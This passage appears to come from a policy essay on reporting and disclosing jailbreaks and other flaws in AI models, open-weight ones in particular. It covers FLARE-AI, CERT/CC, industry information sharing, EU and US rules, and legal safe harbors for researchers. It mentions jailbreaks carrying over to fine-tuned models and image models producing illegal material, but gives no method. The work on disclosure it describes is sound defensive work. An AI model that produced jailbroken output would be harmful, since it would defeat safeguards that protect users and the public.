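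The reporting system is still at an early stage. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, explain that the demonstration version delivers reports only to a few organizations that have agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues also left flaws that spread through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, for future work. This is a big gap for open-weight models because a jailbreak that works on Llama may also work on many of the models people have built from it, and a report that names only Llama wouldn't reach the makers of those models.

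CERT/CC may be able to fill some of that gap. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how reports from FLARE-AI can enter VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Specialists there review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build AI into other products). CERT/CC can also give a flaw a CVE number and publish a note about it. The note could describe the class of jailbreak and recommend a filter without including a working prompt. Because security staff already watch for such notes, it could reach deployers nobody had emailed.

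The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its members share information with each other, so a warning can spread quickly between the large American developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member usually reaches the others. Nvidia and the Open Secure AI Alliance have drafted a separate exchange for findings about AI security incidents. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes it as a way to analyze breaches together. The exchange starts from attacks that have happened, so it may do little about a jailbreak that a researcher finds before attackers use it.

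### Legal duties and protections

The law also focuses on harm that has already occurred. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm wouldn't meet that definition. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that the model was involved in an incident. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for EU regulators, though some of the organizations it contacts can forward reports to them.

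In the US, an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a clearinghouse where government agencies share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has said it will take part. It has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. These commitments are voluntary, and they rely on Anthropic being able to see how people use its models, so a developer of open-weight models could match only some of them.

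Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from accepting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. A developer that can't repair released weights might be especially reluctant to acknowledge a report, since it would then have a record of the danger but no complete fix. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation for companies' silence, but it is hard to test because overworked staff or a badly run inbox would also leave reports unanswered.

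Researchers take a legal risk when they test a hosted model for harmful answers, because doing so can break the company's terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but it excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. Meta promises not to sue under two American laws, on computer misuse and on getting around copyright protections, but only if it decides that the researcher has fully followed its bounty terms.

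*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), written in support of a paper with 34 authors, called on developers to give independent researchers better protection. Researchers probably need this protection less when they study open-weight models. Testing a model on their own computer doesn't involve entering anyone else's system, so laws against computer intrusion are much less likely to apply. The model's license could still restrict what they do, and they could be sued over what they publish, as the Mifare and Megamos researchers were.

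Researchers who jailbreak an image model on their own computers face a greater risk of possessing illegal material. If the model produces sexual images of children, having them on the computer can be a crime even if the researcher only wanted to document the flaw. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on such material. FLARE-AI asks about it at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, so nobody has to send illegal images to show that the safeguards failed.
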